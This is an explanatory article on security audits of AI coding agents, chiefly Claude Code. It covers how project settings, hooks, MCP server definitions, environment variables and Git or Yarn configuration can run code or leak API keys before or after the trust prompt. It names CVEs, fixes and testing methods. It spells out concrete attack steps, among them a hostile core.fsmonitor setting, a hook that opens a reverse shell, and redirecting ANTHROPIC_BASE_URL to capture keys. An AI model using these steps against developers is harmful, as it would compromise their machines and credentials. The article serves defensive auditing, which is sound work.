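# Testing AI coding agents for configuration flaws that run code

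## How a project's settings can make a coding agent run commands

An AI coding agent is a program in which a language model reads and edits a software project and runs commands on the developer's machine. Well-known examples include Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI) and Gemini CLI (Google). Like other development tools, these agents read settings files, some of which sit inside the project folder and are copied along with the source code. Some of those settings name a program for the agent to start. A developer who downloads a stranger's project and opens it in an agent can therefore end up running the stranger's commands, sometimes before typing anything. Security researchers have published audits of this behaviour since 2025. Vendors have responded by releasing patches, rewording warnings and, at least once, saying that the agent was working as designed.

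### The model and the harness

*What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into the AI model and the harness, which is the software, configuration and execution logic around the model. The harness is an ordinary program that loads settings, starts other processes, displays requests for approval and assembles the context, which is the text the model receives. In each round of work, the harness sends the context to the model, the model replies with the tools it selects (such as a file edit or a shell command), and the harness runs them and adds their output to the context for the next round. Li and colleagues number these rounds from 1 and reserve 0 for the launch, when the harness has started but the model has received nothing. Many of the flaws in coding-agent configuration arise in round 0.

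A project can supply material to the model or the harness. An instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code or GEMINI.md for Gemini CLI, is plain text that the harness copies into the model's context at the start of a session. It can affect only what the model tries to do. Anthropic's documentation says that Claude Code, not the model, enforces the permission rules, and that nothing in CLAUDE.md changes what Claude Code allows. Project configuration, meaning the settings files in the project folder, goes to the harness. If an instruction file contains a harmful command, the command runs only if the model tries to run it and the permission rules allow it. If a settings file lists the same command as a startup step, the harness can run it without involving the model or checking the permission rules.

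### From opening a folder to the first prompt

A coding agent reads settings from several levels, or scopes: the project, the user's home folder, and the whole machine or organisation. When two files set the same option, scope determines which value the agent uses. According to Anthropic, Claude Code ranks settings in this order, from highest priority to lowest: the organisation's managed settings, command-line options, the user's private file for the project, the project's shared file, and the user's general settings. OpenAI's *Config basics* likewise ranks a trusted project's files above the user's own file in Codex.

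This ordering suits a team that wants the same checks on every machine, but it also lets a downloaded project override the user's own settings. For example, Claude Code supports hooks, which are commands that the harness runs automatically at set events, such as the start of a session. A user can disable all hooks with a switch in Claude Code's general settings, but Anthropic notes that a project turns them back on if its shared file sets that switch to "false".

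Agents guard against this with a trust prompt, a question on first opening a folder that should come before the harness acts on the folder's settings. An interactive session in Claude Code runs roughly like this:

1. The developer starts the agent in a folder, and the harness reads the settings files it finds. Project rules that forbid an action, or that require a question before it, take effect at once.
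2. If the user has never trusted this folder, the harness shows the trust prompt and waits.
3. The user accepts. The settings that were waiting now apply, among them the project's rules for running commands without a question and most of its environment variables. A separate approval prompt covers any helper servers in the project's `.mcp.json` file.
4. The harness finishes starting up. It runs the hooks for the start of a session, starts local helper servers, and calls the version-control program Git to gather information about the project.
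5. The user types the first prompt, and the model begins to work on it.

The Git calls in step 4 were observed in a test. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) reports that Claude Code makes some of them during startup, without waiting for the model.

Pre-trust execution means that project-controlled code runs before the user answers the question in step 2. Sonar's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* describes two flaws of this kind, which Anthropic had patched by December 16, 2025. Before the patches, starting Claude Code inside a hostile folder was enough to compromise the developer's environment. Code that runs in step 4 is harder to classify because the user has already agreed to something.

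Agents differ in what they restrict in an untrusted folder. Codex skips the project's configuration, hooks and rules but still loads hooks from the user's own folder, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*. Google's *Trusted Folders* describes more restrictions for Gemini CLI, which ignores the project's settings file and environment variable files, connects to no helper servers, and asks before running any tool, even if the user has turned off such prompts. The code editor Zed opens every new folder in a restricted mode because, according to its documentation, a project's settings may require the editor to install and start other programs.

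### Settings that lead to execution

Hooks are the most direct way for a project's settings to run commands. In its simplest form, a hook is a line of text that the harness passes to the system's command shell. Claude Code can run hooks when a session starts or ends, on each turn of the conversation, and before and after each tool use. A team might use one to run a style checker after every edit. The resulting process inherits nearly all of Claude Code's environment variables, which are named values a program receives from whatever started it. Developers often keep passwords and access tokens in these variables.

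MCP servers are helper programs that give the agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard. The harness connects to a remote server at a web address, but runs a local one as a process on the developer's machine. The project's definition of a local server specifies the program to start, its arguments and its environment. That program can run even if the model never uses the server's tools, because the harness has to start it before it can list them. In Datadog's test of Codex, a server from a trusted project ran as soon as the project opened.

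Even the definition of a remote server can cause a local command to run. Claude Code lets a definition name a helper script that prints the login details for the connection. Anthropic states that the harness runs this script in a shell each time it connects, once the folder's trust status permits, and stops waiting for it after ten seconds. If the script comes from a project's `.mcp.json` file or from a plugin, Claude Code first removes credentials such as its own access keys from the script's environment. This limits what a hostile script can steal from the environment but doesn't prevent it from running.

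Environment variables are a less obvious way to run code because they don't name a command. `PATH` lists the folders where the system looks for programs. A project that can set it can put its own folder first, so that a later call to a familiar program runs the project's version. Other variables change what Bash, Node.js or Python loads when it starts. Datadog Security Labs argues that a blocklist of dangerous variable names will always be incomplete, since any program can define variables that make it run code.

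A permission list determines which of the model's commands can run without asking the user. It doesn't start commands itself, so a hostile entry takes effect only when the model proposes a matching command. Broad entries are the risky ones. For example, Anthropic warns that a Git rule with a wildcard before the subcommand also allows the `-c` option, which can make Git run any program the caller chooses. Claude Code merges the lists from all scopes and checks prohibitions first, so a project can add permissions but cannot cancel a user's ban. Since version 2.1.257, a project file can no longer select the mode that skips permission prompts altogether.

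The last group of settings belongs to other software. Git has hooks, and some of its settings name programs to run. Editors have tasks that start when a folder opens, and development containers have setup commands. An agent that calls one of these tools inside a project can set off the commands specified there. Claude Code normally runs read-only Git commands without asking for approval, but in its manual mode it asks when a command changes to another folder and then calls Git, because Git might run that folder's hooks.

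### The assumed attacker

Most of the audits assume an attacker who controls files in the project but has no access to the developer's machine. Li and colleagues also assume that the operating system is secure and up to date, and that the user, the agent's vendor and the model's provider are honest. The attacker then has to get somebody to open the project. Datadog Security Labs suggests several pretexts: a recruiter sets a coding exercise, somebody asks for help with a bug in an open-source project, or an unfamiliar supplier sends a demonstration app. None of these requires the victim to install a suspicious program. Once a command runs, it normally has the user's privileges and can read any files and credentials the user can.

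A configuration flaw differs from prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material the model reads so that the model takes it as an instruction. Prompt injection depends on the model's judgement, and developers have trained recent models to give such text less weight than the user's instructions. With a configuration flaw, the harness parses a file, finds the name of a program and starts it. Even a model that resists every injected instruction cannot prevent this if the program starts before the model's first round. In both of Datadog's tests, code from the project ran without a response from the model and without anyone approving a shell command. A tester therefore does not need to repeat an attempt many times to learn how often a model follows an injected instruction.

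The two kinds of attack can still overlap, because an attacker can use prompt injection to write to a configuration file. Li and colleagues showed that text from a low-trust source, such as a web page, can move into files that the harness loads in later sessions, including configuration files.

### What a configuration audit looks for

An audit asks which settings can cause execution, who can write them, when they take effect, and what the user was told.

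A tester can start with the settings listed in the vendor's documentation. Datadog Security Labs also publishes a text search that checks an agent's configuration folders for field names such as `command`, `args` and `env`, and for the names of risky environment variables. Datadog treats the matches as places to investigate. Finding no matches is weak evidence that the configuration is safe, because a setting can point to another file, and the program that runs may be an ordinary-looking one in the project. Watching which processes the harness starts can reveal ways of running commands that the search terms miss.

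It is not always obvious who can write a setting. Claude Code treats a project's private settings file as the user's own if Git does not track it, but an untracked file can still come from somebody else, for example in a downloaded archive. Before version 2.1.207, Claude Code applied approvals for MCP servers from such a file even in a folder the user had never trusted. It now waits for the trust prompt in nearly all such cases. The agent may be able to write settings too, so a tester also checks whether the model can edit the harness's configuration without the user being asked.

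A project can be harmless when the user accepts it and change afterwards. Claude Code, for example, watches its settings files and applies most edits to the running session, including edits to hooks. An old approval that still covers the new content is a stale approval. Codex addresses part of this problem by recording a fingerprint of each command hook's definition and asking for approval again when the definition changes, but the fingerprint does not cover the contents of a script that the hook calls.

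Coding agents need a separate test in headless mode, which build servers commonly use, because nobody is there to answer a prompt. In this mode, Claude Code loads a project's MCP servers without asking. Gemini CLI instead stops with an error if its folder-trust feature is on and the folder is untrusted, according to Google. Findings and protections from an interactive session may therefore not apply on a build server.

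What the user was told can decide whether a behaviour counts as a flaw at all. In September 2025, Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-37396 · Npm · @Anthropic-Ai/Claude-Code* (2025) recorded a weakness that lay in the wording of Claude Code's trust prompt. The prompt asked whether the user trusted the files in the folder, and did not make clear that a yes would let Claude Code execute those files without further confirmation. Anthropic rewrote the warning. The entry gives the weakness 8.7 on CVSS, the 0 to 10 scale by which the security industry scores severity. (A flaw's public identifier, which lets different reports refer to the same problem, is its CVE number.)

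Adversa AI's 2026 audit, *TrustFall*, reports Anthropic's position that accepting the trust prompt is consent to the project's whole configuration. Adversa AI does not dispute where Anthropic sets this boundary, but objects that the later prompt does not describe what the user is permitting. This dispute does not apply to commands that run before the user accepts the prompt, since the user has not yet consented to anything.

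To prove that a setting causes execution, testers use a visible, harmless action as a marker, such as opening the calculator. In Datadog's test of Claude Code, the project contained a small stand-in for Git that logged its process number and working folder, then passed the call to the real Git so that the session continued normally. With the folder trusted and no prompt sent, a line in that log shows that a file from the project ran on the machine, and the folder name links the line to the test.

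A marker can also show which user's privileges the command ran with. Mindgard's *When Configuration Becomes Code* used a command that prints the current user's identity to demonstrate a flaw in how Aider, another coding agent, loads its repository-level configuration file. Mindgard knew of no patch when it published in May 2026. The defence is to read that file as carefully as one would read a script before starting Aider in an unfamiliar project.

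The tester can use the same marker to test for pre-trust execution by leaving the trust prompt unanswered and checking the log. A second run with the suspect setting removed should leave the log empty; if a line still appears, something else in the project started the command.

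## Check Point's audit of Claude Code: testing settings taken from the documentation

*Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes an audit of Claude Code that started from Anthropic's documentation. Donenfeld and Vanunu, researchers at the security company Check Point, read what a project's settings file could control, then tested one feature after another with a harmless marker. They reported three flaws to Anthropic between July and October 2025. Two let a project run commands on the developer's machine, and the third exposed the user's API key, the secret string a program uses to identify a customer to Anthropic's service. Anthropic fixed all three before Check Point published the audit on February 25, 2026.

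### A settings file that any contributor can edit

The researchers began with `.claude/settings.json`, the project's shared settings file. Anyone who can commit to the repository can edit this file, and Claude Code will load the edited version the next time a colleague starts the program there.

For that reason, Donenfeld and Vanunu argue that the danger extends beyond strangers' projects. An attacker could include the settings in a pull request (a proposed change to a project), surrounded by useful code. An attacker with one compromised employee account could add the same settings to a company's internal repository. The researchers argue that developers see configuration files as metadata and rarely review them as closely as code. This is plausible, but they offer no measurements.

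Check Point's researchers knew from the documentation what each setting was for and when it should take effect. They compared each result with that and with the messages Claude Code showed the user, looking for a marker that appeared earlier, or with less warning, than the user had reason to expect.

### Hooks that ran after a vague question

Check Point's researchers first tested hooks, a feature that Anthropic had only recently released. They wrote a project settings file with a single hook that opened the calculator at the start of a session. Anthropic had added the session-start event in version 1.0.62. It suits an audit because the tester only has to start Claude Code in the folder, without giving the model a task.

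The trust prompt appeared as expected. It asked Donenfeld and Vanunu whether they trusted the files in the folder and mentioned that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission". They took this to mean that another question would come before any command ran, which was reasonable because in an ordinary session Claude Code displays shell commands the model proposes and waits for approval. When they chose "Yes, proceed", the calculator opened at once with no second question. The session then looked completely normal. To show what an attacker could do with the same hook, they replaced the calculator with a reverse shell, which gives someone elsewhere a command line on the victim's machine.

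The command ran after the user had answered the trust prompt, so this was not pre-trust execution. The fault was an omission in the prompt's wording, the same weakness that Positive Technologies recorded. GitLab's copy of the advisory, *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025), lists version 1.0.87 as the first with the clearer warning. Anthropic told the researchers that it planned further protections with finer control over individual risks.

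A tester who repeats the calculator test on the fixed version should therefore still expect the calculator to open after they answer yes to the prompt. To retest the fix, the tester reads the new prompt and checks whether it prepares the user for this. Later changes to the wording can undo this kind of fix, and Adversa AI argues that Anthropic weakened the wording again in version 2.1.

### Project settings that approved the project's own servers

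The second test followed from Anthropic's fix for the first flaw. Donenfeld and Vanunu had moved on to MCP servers, which a project defines in its `.mcp.json` file, and had written a fake server whose start command opened the calculator. When they started Claude Code, they saw the new prompt that Anthropic had written in response to their first report. It warned that commands in `.mcp.json` might run and emphasized the risk of proceeding. They judged that an attacker would now find it much harder to persuade a user to accept, so they looked for a way to run the command without the user's approval.

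Check Point's researchers found two options in the settings documentation for approving MCP servers in advance. `enableAllProjectMcpServers` approves every server in the project's `.mcp.json` file, while `enabledMcpjsonServers` approves only the servers it lists. A team can use them to share a database or GitHub connection without asking each developer to set it up. However, Claude Code accepted both options from the project's own settings file, so the person who defined a server could also approve it.

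The researchers added the approval to their test project and started Claude Code again. This time the calculator opened on top of the trust prompt, before they could have read it. The screen showed the calculator running while the prompt was still unanswered, which is enough to establish pre-trust execution. The improved warning could not prevent this because the harness did not wait for the answer.

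According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, the cause was a bug in how the trust prompt was implemented. Anthropic's fix in version 1.0.111 makes the servers wait for the user's approval even if the project's settings contain either option. Adversa AI notes that Claude Code still accepts both options from project files and applies them once the user trusts the folder.

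The same database entry includes two risk assessments. On the day Anthropic published the flaw, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation but rated the possible technical impact as total. By October 29, 2026, the flaw's EPSS score, a statistical forecast of the chance that attackers will exploit it within 30 days, was about 25%, higher than the scores of roughly 98% of scored flaws. A score that high is a reason for anyone who updates Claude Code by hand to check the version.

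### A traffic proxy that revealed the API key

Donenfeld and Vanunu already knew that a project could run commands, and they wanted to know what else its settings file controlled. The file can also define environment variables. One of these, `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, sets the address where Claude Code sends its requests to the model. Companies use it to route those requests through their own gateway.

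The researchers first used the variable to study how Claude Code communicates with Anthropic. They pointed it at mitmproxy, a program that sits between a client and a server and displays the traffic passing through it. They noticed that Claude Code sent several requests before the user had answered the trust prompt. These requests appeared to set up the session, and they included the names of files in the project and recent commit messages. Each request also contained the full API key in readable form.

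An attacker would only need to replace the researchers' address with another one. If a developer then downloaded the project and started Claude Code, the tool would send the key to the attacker's server before the developer decided whether to trust the folder.

The calculator test would have missed this flaw, because exploiting the flaw starts no new program. A proxy shows where requests go, when they leave and what they contain, including any credentials. On a version with the fix, it should record no requests to the model's service until the user accepts the trust prompt. However, a proxy set up through this variable receives only the traffic that the variable controls, so a tester who wants to see every connection also needs to capture traffic in the operating system.

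Donenfeld and Vanunu then examined what a thief could do with the key. The thief could run up charges on the victim's account, but the researchers considered access to Workspaces more serious. Workspaces is a feature of Anthropic's developer service that lets several API keys share one store of files, which belong to the workspace and not to the key that uploaded them. In a test workspace with two keys, the service refused to let the researchers download an uploaded file, but they obtained an identical copy by another route. They describe the download restriction as a design choice and not a security boundary. They concluded that a thief with one key could read, replace or delete files that other team members had uploaded. The thief could also fill the workspace's 100 GB of storage or use up its credit.

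This reach is hard to reconcile with the official severity score. GitHub assigned the flaw a CVSS score of 5.3, or medium, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database. The score is based on a low impact on Claude Code itself and none on any other system. That may be fair for a developer whose key gives access to nothing else, but the test suggests that the score is too low for a team with a shared workspace.

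### Matching the findings to their advisories

Check Point's summary assigns CVE-2025-59536 only to the MCP flaw. The hook flaw has no CVE number, only the GitHub advisory identifier GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6. The title of Check Point's report lists two CVE numbers for three findings, so readers can easily attach the first number to both of the flaws that ran commands. The Hacker News (2026) also lists three separate entries, but describes the hook flaw as a "user consent bypass", which is Check Point's name for the MCP flaw.

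The surest way to tell the two apart is by timing, since the GitHub advisory without a CVE number concerns commands that ran after the user accepted the prompt, while CVE-2025-59536 concerns code that ran before. The CVE entry mentions neither hooks nor MCP, but its publication date matches the one in Check Point's timeline for the second finding.

The report and fix dates in this table are Check Point's.

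| Finding | Reported | Fixed | Days to fix | Advisory | First fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hooks ran after an unclear prompt | July 21, 2025 | August 26, 2025 | 36 | GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6 | 1.0.87 |
| Project settings approved the project's own MCP servers | September 3, 2025 | September 22, 2025 | 19 | CVE-2025-59536 | 1.0.111 |
| Redirected address exposed the API key | October 28, 2025 | December 28, 2025 | 61 | CVE-2026-21852 | 2.0.65 |

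The severity scores for the first two findings vary slightly, probably because they come from different versions of CVSS. GitLab gives the hook flaw 8.8, while The Hacker News gives it 8.7. The MCP flaw has both scores in a single entry, 8.8 under CVSS 3.1 and 8.7 under CVSS 4.0. The flaw that Anthropic fixed by rewriting a warning scores as high as the one that bypassed the warning altogether, because CVSS mainly measures how easily an attacker can use a flaw and how much damage follows, and a hostile command does the same damage in both cases.

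Anthropic's first fix took several rounds of revision with the researchers. Eight days after it was finished, Check Point reported the second flaw. Anthropic fixed this flaw faster than the other two, possibly because running code before the trust prompt plainly breaks the rule the prompt exists to enforce.

The date of the third fix is uncertain. Anthropic dates version 2.0.65 to December 11, 2025, which would make the wait 44 days instead of 61. December 28 does not match any release, since the release notes list no new version between December 19 and January 7. It may be the day Check Point confirmed the fix, but neither company explains the difference. The Hacker News gives later months for all three fixes (September, October and January), apparently because it used the dates of the public advisories.

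By Check Point's dates, Anthropic published the advisory for the first finding three days after the fix, the second after 11 days and the third after 24. Users with automatic updates received the new versions without having to act. People who update by hand could not have learned of the fixes from the release notes, which have no entry for version 1.0.87 and don't mention the security fixes in the entries for 1.0.111 and 2.0.65. Somebody checking whether an old installation is safe can instead compare its version number with the advisories.

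### Two accounts of the third fix

Donenfeld and Vanunu write that Claude Code now holds back all network requests until the user accepts the trust prompt. Adversa AI, in a table of earlier patches, instead describes the fix as a block on setting the address from project scope. With the first fix, a project could still redirect the requests once the user trusts the folder, but with the second it never could.

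Neither advisory for this flaw settles the question. NVD records that version 2.0.65 contains a patch but does not describe it. In GCVE's *GHSA-jh7p-qr78-84p7* (2026), Anthropic explains the fault and asks users to update. Both advisories describe a timing problem, in which Claude Code sent requests before the trust prompt appeared. That fits Check Point's account somewhat better, and Check Point worked with Anthropic on the fixes.

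A later test provides stronger evidence. *Your Claude Code Token Might End Somewhere You Don’t Expect* (2026), by the research team at the security company Backslash, reports that version 2.1.220 still followed an address from the project's settings file after the user had trusted the folder. Anthropic could have blocked the setting in December 2025 and allowed it again later, but the simpler explanation is that it only changed the order of events, so Check Point's description is the better supported of the two.

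The fix therefore protects users only until they answer the trust prompt. It does not protect headless runs, which have no prompt. The user's approval can also become stale, a weakness that the code editor Cursor had in another form (CVE-2025-54136). Anthropic rated Backslash's report "Informative", and Backslash knew of no fix when it published in August 2026. Backslash advises developers to review the `env` block of `.claude/settings.json` as they would executable code. For unattended jobs, it recommends Anthropic's automation token over a developer's personal login, because Anthropic's servers accept that token for fewer purposes.

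### Settings that the audit did not cover

Donenfeld and Vanunu describe the features that failed but do not say how many others they tried, so their results cannot show that the remaining settings were safe. Anthropic has since had to fix several more.

Version 2.0.65, which closed the third flaw, also added a setting that names a command for searching files. In version 2.1.51, Anthropic fixed a security issue that let this command, and another that fills the status line, run before the user had trusted the folder. An audit based on the summer 2025 documentation could not have tested the file-search setting, because the setting did not yet exist.

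Version 2.1.69 of Claude Code fixed another flaw involving MCP servers. Before that version, accepting the trust prompt for the first time could enable every server in a project's `.mcp.json` file without asking the user for the required separate approval. Claude Code Changelog's *v2.1.69* (2026) dates the release to March 5, eight days after Check Point published its audit.

Anthropic was still making more actions in Claude Code wait for the trust check in autumn 2026. On October 30, it changed the `/ultrareview` command to check whether the user trusts the folder before calling Git. On November 6, it made a similar change for folders that a user adds to a session, so that Claude Code registers the plugin marketplaces (catalogues of add-ons) listed in such a folder only after the user has accepted its trust prompt.

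## Sonar's trace of what Claude Code ran before asking for trust

Check Point's researchers used Anthropic's documentation, which covers Claude Code's own settings, to choose what to test. But Claude Code also calls other programs as it starts, and those programs have settings too. Yaniv Nizry, a researcher at the code-analysis company Sonar, looked for flaws there by recording what Claude Code did before it displayed the trust prompt. Sonar reported two groups of flaws, one in how Claude Code called Git and one in how it handled its own project settings file.

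### Recording the startup

Nizry's log listed the files Claude Code opened and the commands it ran between launch and the trust prompt. For each entry in such a log, a tester works out what the project could change. If the project can choose what runs, the entry is a case of pre-trust execution.

For a file, the tester checks whether it is in the project folder and whether the harness acts on any command inside it. Processes need a closer look because Claude Code may start a well-known program with fixed arguments that the project cannot alter, but that program may read a configuration file in the current folder. The project can control the program through this file even if Claude Code never opens it.

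Sonar had already used this approach on Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor. Sonar ran ProcessMonitor, a macOS tool that prints every new process with its arguments, and saw VS Code call Git several times before the trust prompt appeared.

A trace identifies settings that might run code, but the tester still has to confirm each one. Sonar did this by putting a harmless command in each setting that either wrote the user's identity to a temporary file or opened the calculator.

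A trace also covers only one version on one machine. Anthropic sometimes changes the startup sequence for reasons unrelated to security. In March 2026, for example, it removed a Git call to speed up one startup option. A clean log for one release is therefore weak evidence about the next.

### How a status check starts another program

In the trace, Nizry noticed the command `git status`, which lists the files a developer has changed since the last commit. Developers run it many times a day and think of it as read-only.

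Git can take a long time to check every file in a large project for changes. According to Git's documentation, the setting `core.fsmonitor` can hold the path of a program that identifies the files that may have changed since a given time, so that Git can skip the rest. Git runs whatever command the setting contains, whether or not that command monitors files. Most Git commands that need information about the project's files will run it, including `git status` and `git diff`.

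As in Claude Code, a project's Git settings override the user's general ones. They are in a file called `.git/config`. Before the fix, an attack on a Claude Code user would have gone like this:

1. The attacker writes a command into the `core.fsmonitor` setting in `.git/config` and sends the folder to a developer.
2. The developer starts Claude Code in the folder.
3. The harness runs `git status`.
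4. Git reads the setting and runs the attacker's command with the developer's privileges.
5. Claude Code displays the trust prompt.

By step 5, the user's answer to the trust prompt no longer matters. The attacker did not need to change any of Claude Code's settings, and a review of the `.claude` folder would have found nothing wrong.

### The same flaw in code editors

VS Code had its own trust prompt, which Microsoft introduced because opening a project could start package managers and other outside programs. But its built-in Git extension was marked as able to run in untrusted folders. The extension immediately ran Git commands, including `git status`, so that users would see useful information as soon as the editor opened.

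Microsoft responded by turning off the whole Git extension until the user trusts the folder. OSV's *CVE-2021-43891* (2021), an entry in an open database of software flaws, lists 1.63.2 as the first fixed version. Sonar lists only versions before 1.63.1 as affected, but OSV also counts 1.63.1 as vulnerable.

Sonar found the same problem in JetBrains editors, whose Git plugin also ran before the user had trusted the project. Sonar identifies the flaw as CVE-2022-24346 and says JetBrains put the plugin behind its trust check in version 2021.3.1. But JetBrains (2022) describes CVE-2022-24346 as possible code execution through right-to-left override characters, which change the direction in which text appears. Its description of CVE-2022-24345, code that could run without permission when a user opened a project, is closer to Sonar's finding, but JetBrains lists that fix under version 2021.2.4.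 For an old installation, the safer version to check for is therefore 2021.3.1, the later of the two.

GitHub accepted the risk in its editor Atom, which had no trust feature. Sonar also demonstrated the attack in terminals. Some developers add a script to their command prompt to show the state of the current repository, and this script calls Git each time the prompt appears. If the script was vulnerable, moving into a hostile folder was enough to run the attacker's command.

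These cases were public well before Nizry examined Claude Code. The agent had a trust prompt much like the one in VS Code, but it ran the same Git command before showing the prompt.

### Clones and copied folders

The Git attack depends on the developer receiving a `.git` folder that somebody else prepared, for example inside a zip file. Cloning a repository downloads its files and history but not its local settings or hooks. Git's manual therefore describes it as generally safe to clone an untrusted repository and look through it with commands such as `git log`.

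By default, Git will not run in a repository that another user of the machine owns. This safeguard doesn't protect a developer who unpacks a repository from an archive, because the developer then owns the files.

Cloning a hostile repository was not enough to exploit the flaws in Git's settings, although Sonar's article on Claude Code describes cloning or downloading one as enough for an attack. In one of Sonar's demonstrations, the tester cloned a public project and then edited `.git/config` by hand. An attacker would have had to send the project as copied files. That is plausible for a recruiter's coding exercise, but the attack would not work in the more common case, where a developer clones a project from GitHub.

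Claude Code's `.claude/settings.json` is different because it is an ordinary project file, so people get it with the source code when they clone the repository. The flaws Sonar found in how Claude Code handles this file could therefore affect many more people.

Git's manual recommends that a developer who receives a folder as an archive unpack it, clone it with `git clone --no-local`, and work in the new copy, which has fresh Git settings. The copy still contains any Claude Code settings that the sender committed, so the developer has to check those separately.

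A clone can carry hostile Git settings in one unusual case, when it contains a bare repository. A bare repository, the form that servers normally use, has no working files and keeps its settings file at its top level. An attacker can hide one inside a larger project as a subfolder of ordinary files. The Git developer Derrick Stolee (2022) notes in *What is Git's Security Boundary?* that its settings take effect only when the user moves into that subfolder, so the attacker also has to persuade somebody to go there. A coding agent that runs Git commands in subfolders could go there without being persuaded.

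Users can guard against this by setting `safe.bareRepository` to `explicit` in their own Git configuration. Git then ignores bare repositories unless the user names one directly. Schindelin (2026), in *safe.bareRepository*, proposed making `explicit` the default in builds of Git that include breaking changes.

### Five Git commands that remained

In version 2.0.34, Claude Code stopped running `git status` before the user accepted the trust prompt. This closed the `core.fsmonitor` route, though Sonar does not say whether Anthropic made the change for that reason. Nizry then traced version 2.0.50, the latest at the time, and found that Claude Code still ran five other Git commands too early. They looked up:

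- the address of the remote repository
- the user's email address
- whether the folder belonged to a Git project
- the names of files modified in the last 1,000 commits
- the project's worktrees, which are additional working copies of the same repository

According to Sonar, none of these commands triggered `core.fsmonitor`, so Nizry needed another setting that would make one of them start a program. Nizry focused on `git log`, which read the commit history.

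The first candidate was the pager, the program that shows long output one screen at a time. A repository's Git settings can specify which pager to use, and `git log` normally runs it. When Nizry tried this with Claude Code, the pager didn't run, because Git starts one only when its output goes to a terminal, and Claude Code collects the output in memory.

Sonar next tried the settings for external comparison programs, which Git can use to display the differences between two versions of a file. These failed as well, because `git log` starts such a program only if the caller explicitly allows it and asks for the contents of the changes, and Claude Code had asked only for file names.

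The successful attempt combined two settings. One made `git log` run an extra check on each commit using a separate program, and the other told Git which program to use. The project also needed at least one commit of the type the check applies to, which many public projects already have. With these in place, the calculator opened before the trust prompt.

The two failures show why a tester should run the agent rather than only repeat its commands by hand. In a terminal, the hostile pager would have started, and the tester would have recorded a flaw that Claude Code did not have. The options that Claude Code passed to Git also blocked the comparison programs, but probably by accident. If a later version retrieved the content of changes and allowed external programs to display it, a setting that Nizry had found harmless would put users at risk.

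### Removing a command or removing the project's control

Version 2.0.34 removed one command but still let the project control the settings for all the others. If Anthropic had kept removing commands one at a time, each removal would have protected users only against combinations that somebody had already found.

Blocking dangerous settings individually has the same weakness. Sonar argued in an earlier article that listing the "safe" Git settings would be very hard, because a repository's configuration can start hidden commands in many ways. In a 2017 discussion, Git developer Jeff King had similarly warned that if developers had to mark each unsafe option, they would probably miss one, or later add a new option without marking it correctly.

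Stolee suggested a more thorough change to Git. A repository could still choose outside programs, but only ones that the user or the machine's administrator had approved or that were on a list of known tools. This would have protected every editor and agent that calls Git. It would also have meant abandoning the folder where repositories keep their hooks, and Stolee doubted that developers could find and convert every place where Git starts a program.

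An easier option for an agent's vendor is to make every Git call wait until the user trusts the folder. Microsoft did this in VS Code, and Sonar recommends the same for anything that runs commands or loads risky configuration. The wait has little effect on users. An editor can't display some information right away, but a coding agent doesn't need the project's history until the model starts work, which happens after the trust prompt anyway.

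Anthropic closed the remaining Git route in version 2.0.71, but the general problem returned in 2026. Manifold tested seven agents and found it in others too.

Delaying the calls restores the developer's chance to decline, but it does not make Git's settings safe. A developer who accepts the trust prompt to look through an unfamiliar archive may still run whatever its `.git/config` specifies.

### Two project settings that ran too early

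In Sonar's other group of flaws, Claude Code acted on two settings in the project settings file before showing the trust prompt. Both settings exist to run commands.

The `apiKeyHelper` setting names a script that supplies the user's API key. Claude Code ran this script in a shell during startup, before asking for trust. It may have done so this early because it needs a key to contact the model. A hostile project could substitute its own script.

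The other setting was a hook. Check Point's session-start hook had run only after the user accepted the trust prompt. Sonar's example used a hook set to run when a subagent, a helper to which the main agent delegates a task, finishes its work. No subagent should have been running at launch, and Sonar does not explain why the hook ran. Together, the two results suggest that a tester should try every hook event separately, including those that seem impossible at that point in the session.

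Version 2.0.71 made Claude Code wait for trust before applying either setting, but it still ran the commands for the status line and file search without waiting. Anthropic had again fixed particular settings but not similar ones, and it fixed these two later.

### A version check that loaded the project's code

In an older flaw, Claude Code ran `yarn --version` before the trust prompt to check the user's version of Yarn, a package manager that downloads the libraries a JavaScript project depends on. GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) explains that even this version check was enough for Yarn to read the project's configuration and run code from it.

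The configuration could do this either by listing plugins, which Yarn loaded as it started, or by using a setting called `yarnPath` to point to a different copy of Yarn inside the project. Teams use `yarnPath` so that everyone works with the same version. To report that version, the installed Yarn has to run the project's copy, which an attacker can replace with anything. Unlike Git's local settings, Yarn's configuration is stored in ordinary project files, so it can arrive with a clone.

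A trace would have shown the version check on many machines, but only some of them would have produced a marker. MITRE's *Claude Code vulnerable to command execution prior to startup trust dialog* (2025), the official record of the flaw, limits it to machines with Yarn 3.0 or later. A tester with an older version of Yarn could easily have dismissed the version check as harmless. This is a reason to examine what each program in the log can do, and to repeat the test with the versions developers use.

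Benjamin Faller of the security company Redguard and Michael Hess reported the problem, and Anthropic fixed it in version 1.0.39, before the August 2025 fix for Check Point's first finding. Anthropic therefore already knew that a seemingly harmless query to another program could run a project's code, yet Claude Code kept running `git status` at startup until version 2.0.34.

The flaw's severity score is 9.8 in GitLab's entry, under CVSS 3.1, and 7.7 in MITRE's, under CVSS 4.0. The attack worked only if the developer started Claude Code in the hostile folder with a suitable version of Yarn installed. The lower score takes both conditions into account, while the higher one assumes that the victim does not have to do anything.

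The flaw also seems to have two CVE numbers. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59828* (2025) has the same explanation and credits the same people as the other entry, but is dated September 24, eight weeks earlier. GCVE (2025) gives the same fixed version, 1.0.39, but includes machines with Yarn 2.0 or later and lists Yarn Classic as unaffected. These may be two closely related flaws or one that Anthropic published twice, but updating to 1.0.39 or later resolves both entries.

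## Manifold's test of one Git setting across seven agents

Sonar traced only Claude Code, but any program that calls Git in a folder from someone else can start the command named in `core.fsmonitor`, the Git setting Sonar used. Variant testing looks for a known flaw like this one in every product of the same kind. It finds only flaws related to the original, but it takes less work than a fresh audit because the tester already knows which setting to change and what result to expect, and can open the same test folder in each product.

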